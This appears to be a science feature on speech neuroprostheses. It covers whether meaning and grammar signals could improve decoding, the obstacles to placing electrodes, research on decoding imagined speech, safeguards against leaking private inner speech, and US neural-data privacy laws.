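For someone with a working motor cortex, most of the delay in a speech device comes after the neural signals arrive. Harrell's device showed words as he attempted them, with a lag of about a fifth of a second. The system then reprocessed the whole sentence, and a large language model compared the candidates. This took a median of 1.8 seconds, or 5.2 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. The signals in Cai's study came up to a second before the word, and such information could shorten the wait if it ruled out candidates early.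 It could also lead a device to say a word that the person was about to change.

Signals for meaning could also help a device choose between sentences that sound alike. In the goat example, if signals from electrodes in a language area favoured an animal over a piece of clothing by 3 to 1, the odds for "coat" would fall from about 10.5 to 1 to 3.5 to 1, and the device would still choose the wrong word. If the language model and the sounds together had favoured "coat" by only 2 to 1, the same signal would have led the device to choose "goat". A weak signal for meaning can therefore correct the device when the odds are close, but recovering an unlikely word takes several signals that point to the same meaning.

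The case for decoding grammar is weaker, because language models already predict it well. After "bring my", the next word is almost certain to be a noun or an adjective, so recording a neuron that fires before nouns adds little. Grammar signals might be more useful for a synthetic voice. In "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", either the speaker or the elephant could be wearing the pajamas, and a speaker can use a pause to show which is meant. A device that detected the phrase structure could put the pause in the right place. Signals from the speech motor cortex may already be enough for this, since the Davis system uses them to capture intonation.

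Adding signals for grammar and meaning to a working decoder would show whether they lower its word error rate. The accounts of Cai's study do not describe such a test.

### Obstacles

Signals for language are weaker than those for movement. Jamali and colleagues identified a word's category of meaning 36 per cent of the time at best, against 11 per cent for guessing. Researchers using signals from T12's motor cortex identified attempted words 94 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for guessing. The comparison is rough, because Jamali's participants were listening to sentences, while T12 was repeatedly attempting the same isolated words. But the gap is large and helps explain why engineers put their electrodes in motor cortex.

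Placing an array is also difficult because the grammar neurons Sares described were widely scattered, with only about four tuned to part of speech in an average session. A surgeon could not expect one small array to pick up most of the signal.

Putting electrodes in a language area may also leave fewer electrodes for motor cortex. Willett and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of electrodes cut the word error rate by about 43 per cent. Moving half of a device's electrodes out of motor cortex would therefore increase errors by about 75 per cent, and the new signals would have to remove about 43 per cent of the resulting errors to break even. Surgeons can avoid the trade-off by implanting more arrays, but that adds risk.

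Time is another constraint. The Transmitter's *How BCIs reveal the speaking brain* (2026) points out that single-neuron studies take place in short hospital sessions, whereas speech implants stay in for the long term. Cai's participants said 1,895 sentences in total, less than a fifth of the number T12 alone attempted for training. No one yet knows whether grammar neurons keep their tuning for years, but the evidence from motor cortex is encouraging. More than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays could still detect spikes after 19 months, and activity patterns during speech stayed similar on three of the four arrays. Even so, his device retrained itself continuously in the background to keep up with slow changes.

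Cai's team could label every word because the participants spoke aloud. Paralysed users can't provide such a transcript, so engineers ask them to attempt sentences shown on a screen. This works for sounds because the mouth makes much the same movements whether or not the words are the user's own. It may work badly for meaning and grammar, because someone who reads a sentence does not have to compose it. One solution is to train on sentences the user has composed, as Harrell's device did. When he confirmed that a sentence was correct, the system kept it as training data. However, these data leave out the sentences the device got wrong, where extra signals would be most useful.

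Language loss after a stroke, known as *aphasia*, may be the hardest problem. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022) notes that people who have lost the ability to articulate can have intact language and thinking. Current devices serve these people, but aphasia damages language itself. Someone with aphasia may know what a fork is for but be unable to find the word, and the brain may then never produce the signal that a word decoder needs. A language model could repair the grammar of a broken sentence, but it could not identify the noun the person had in mind. Recordings from neurons that represent meaning might narrow the choice if those neurons survived the stroke. Cai's participants had intact language in the areas recorded, so their data cannot show whether this would work.

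### Decoding unspoken speech

Harrell still moved his face during "silent" speech. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a device could decode words that people only imagine saying. Ziv Williams, who supervised the June 2026 study, is a co-author. The Stanford-led team worked with T12, Harrell, T16 and a man with ALS known as T17, who could move only his eyes.

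The participants first tried to say, imagined, heard or silently read seven short words. In three of the four people, recordings from the lower part of the speech motor cortex distinguished the words above chance in every condition. For participant T12, accuracy was 98 per cent for attempted speech and 73 per cent for one kind of imagined speech, against 14 per cent for guessing. Each word produced a similar pattern of neural activity in all conditions, but the pattern was weaker when the person did not try to speak.

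Three participants then imagined whole sentences that they had seen on a screen, and the system decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, they ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. These rates are much worse than those for attempted speech, but the participants preferred imagining because it took less effort.

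#### Words the user did not mean to share

People also talk to themselves without being asked to. Kunz and colleagues gave T12 a memory task in which she saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Many people remember such a sequence by repeating the words in their heads. The team could decode each arrow's direction above chance from an array in her speech motor cortex. To check that the signal did not come from planning the hand movements, they ran the task with a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, and with a drawing of the path, which is easier to remember as an image. They could not decode the directions above chance in either version. With three arrows, the signal was stronger when they asked T12 to remember them in words than when they asked her to picture them.

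In another test, Harrell and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. The language model in this test treated each number separately, so it could not have created the upward trend by itself.

The team also tested open-ended thought, for example by asking participants to think about a favourite film quotation or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words for the verbal prompts, but the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues state that they could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

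NIH suggested inferring "speech-related thoughts." Researchers had already decoded sentences that people deliberately said in their heads, using motor cortex, ten months before the release. The evidence is much weaker for thought in general, and some thoughts may not take the form of words. Cai's study does not change this, because its participants spoke aloud, but it raises the possibility of reading words earlier, when the speaker may still be deciding whether to say them.

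#### Safeguards

A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined speech above chance, so a user might broadcast private words by accident. Kunz and colleagues found a signal that could prevent this. Besides the pattern for each word, the motor cortex showed a difference in average activity between attempted and imagined speech, which they call the "motor-intent" dimension. It was present even in participant T17, whose attempts to speak produced no visible movement.

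The team used this difference to train a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. The decoder ignored them and still decoded attempted speech accurately, but the team tested it only on recorded data. The method depends on a signal in motor cortex, and Kunz and colleagues did not look for an equivalent in the frontal and temporal language areas, where a device based on Cai's findings would record.

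People who want to use imagined speech need another kind of protection, because a device that decodes it cannot also filter it out. For them, the team tested a mental password that kept the device locked until the user imagined a particular keyword. In real-time tests with T12, the device correctly detected whether she had done so 98.75 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 93.2 to nearly 100 per cent). Harrell produced about 410 sentences per day of use. If a user had to unlock the device for each sentence, an error rate of 1.25 per cent would mean about five mistakes a day, and the lower end of the interval would mean about 28. Some of these would only be failures to unlock, which would annoy the user without revealing anything.

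#### Rules on neural data

Technical safeguards limit what a device says aloud, but not what happens to the recordings. In 2024, California (Senate Bill 1223) and Colorado (House Bill 24-1058) extended their privacy laws to neural data. Both bills class it as sensitive and define it as information obtained by measuring activity in a person's central or peripheral nervous system. The laws they amend largely exempt clinical research, so people in trials depend mainly on research rules for protection.

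Ethics boards approved Harrell's trial, and he gave written consent. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates such trials, and he could use the device without researchers present only after the trial's terms were changed. The system saved his neural data and sentences for training by default, but he could turn on a "privacy mode" in which it worked normally and stored nothing. Card and colleagues have kept the recordings and transcripts from his independent use private.
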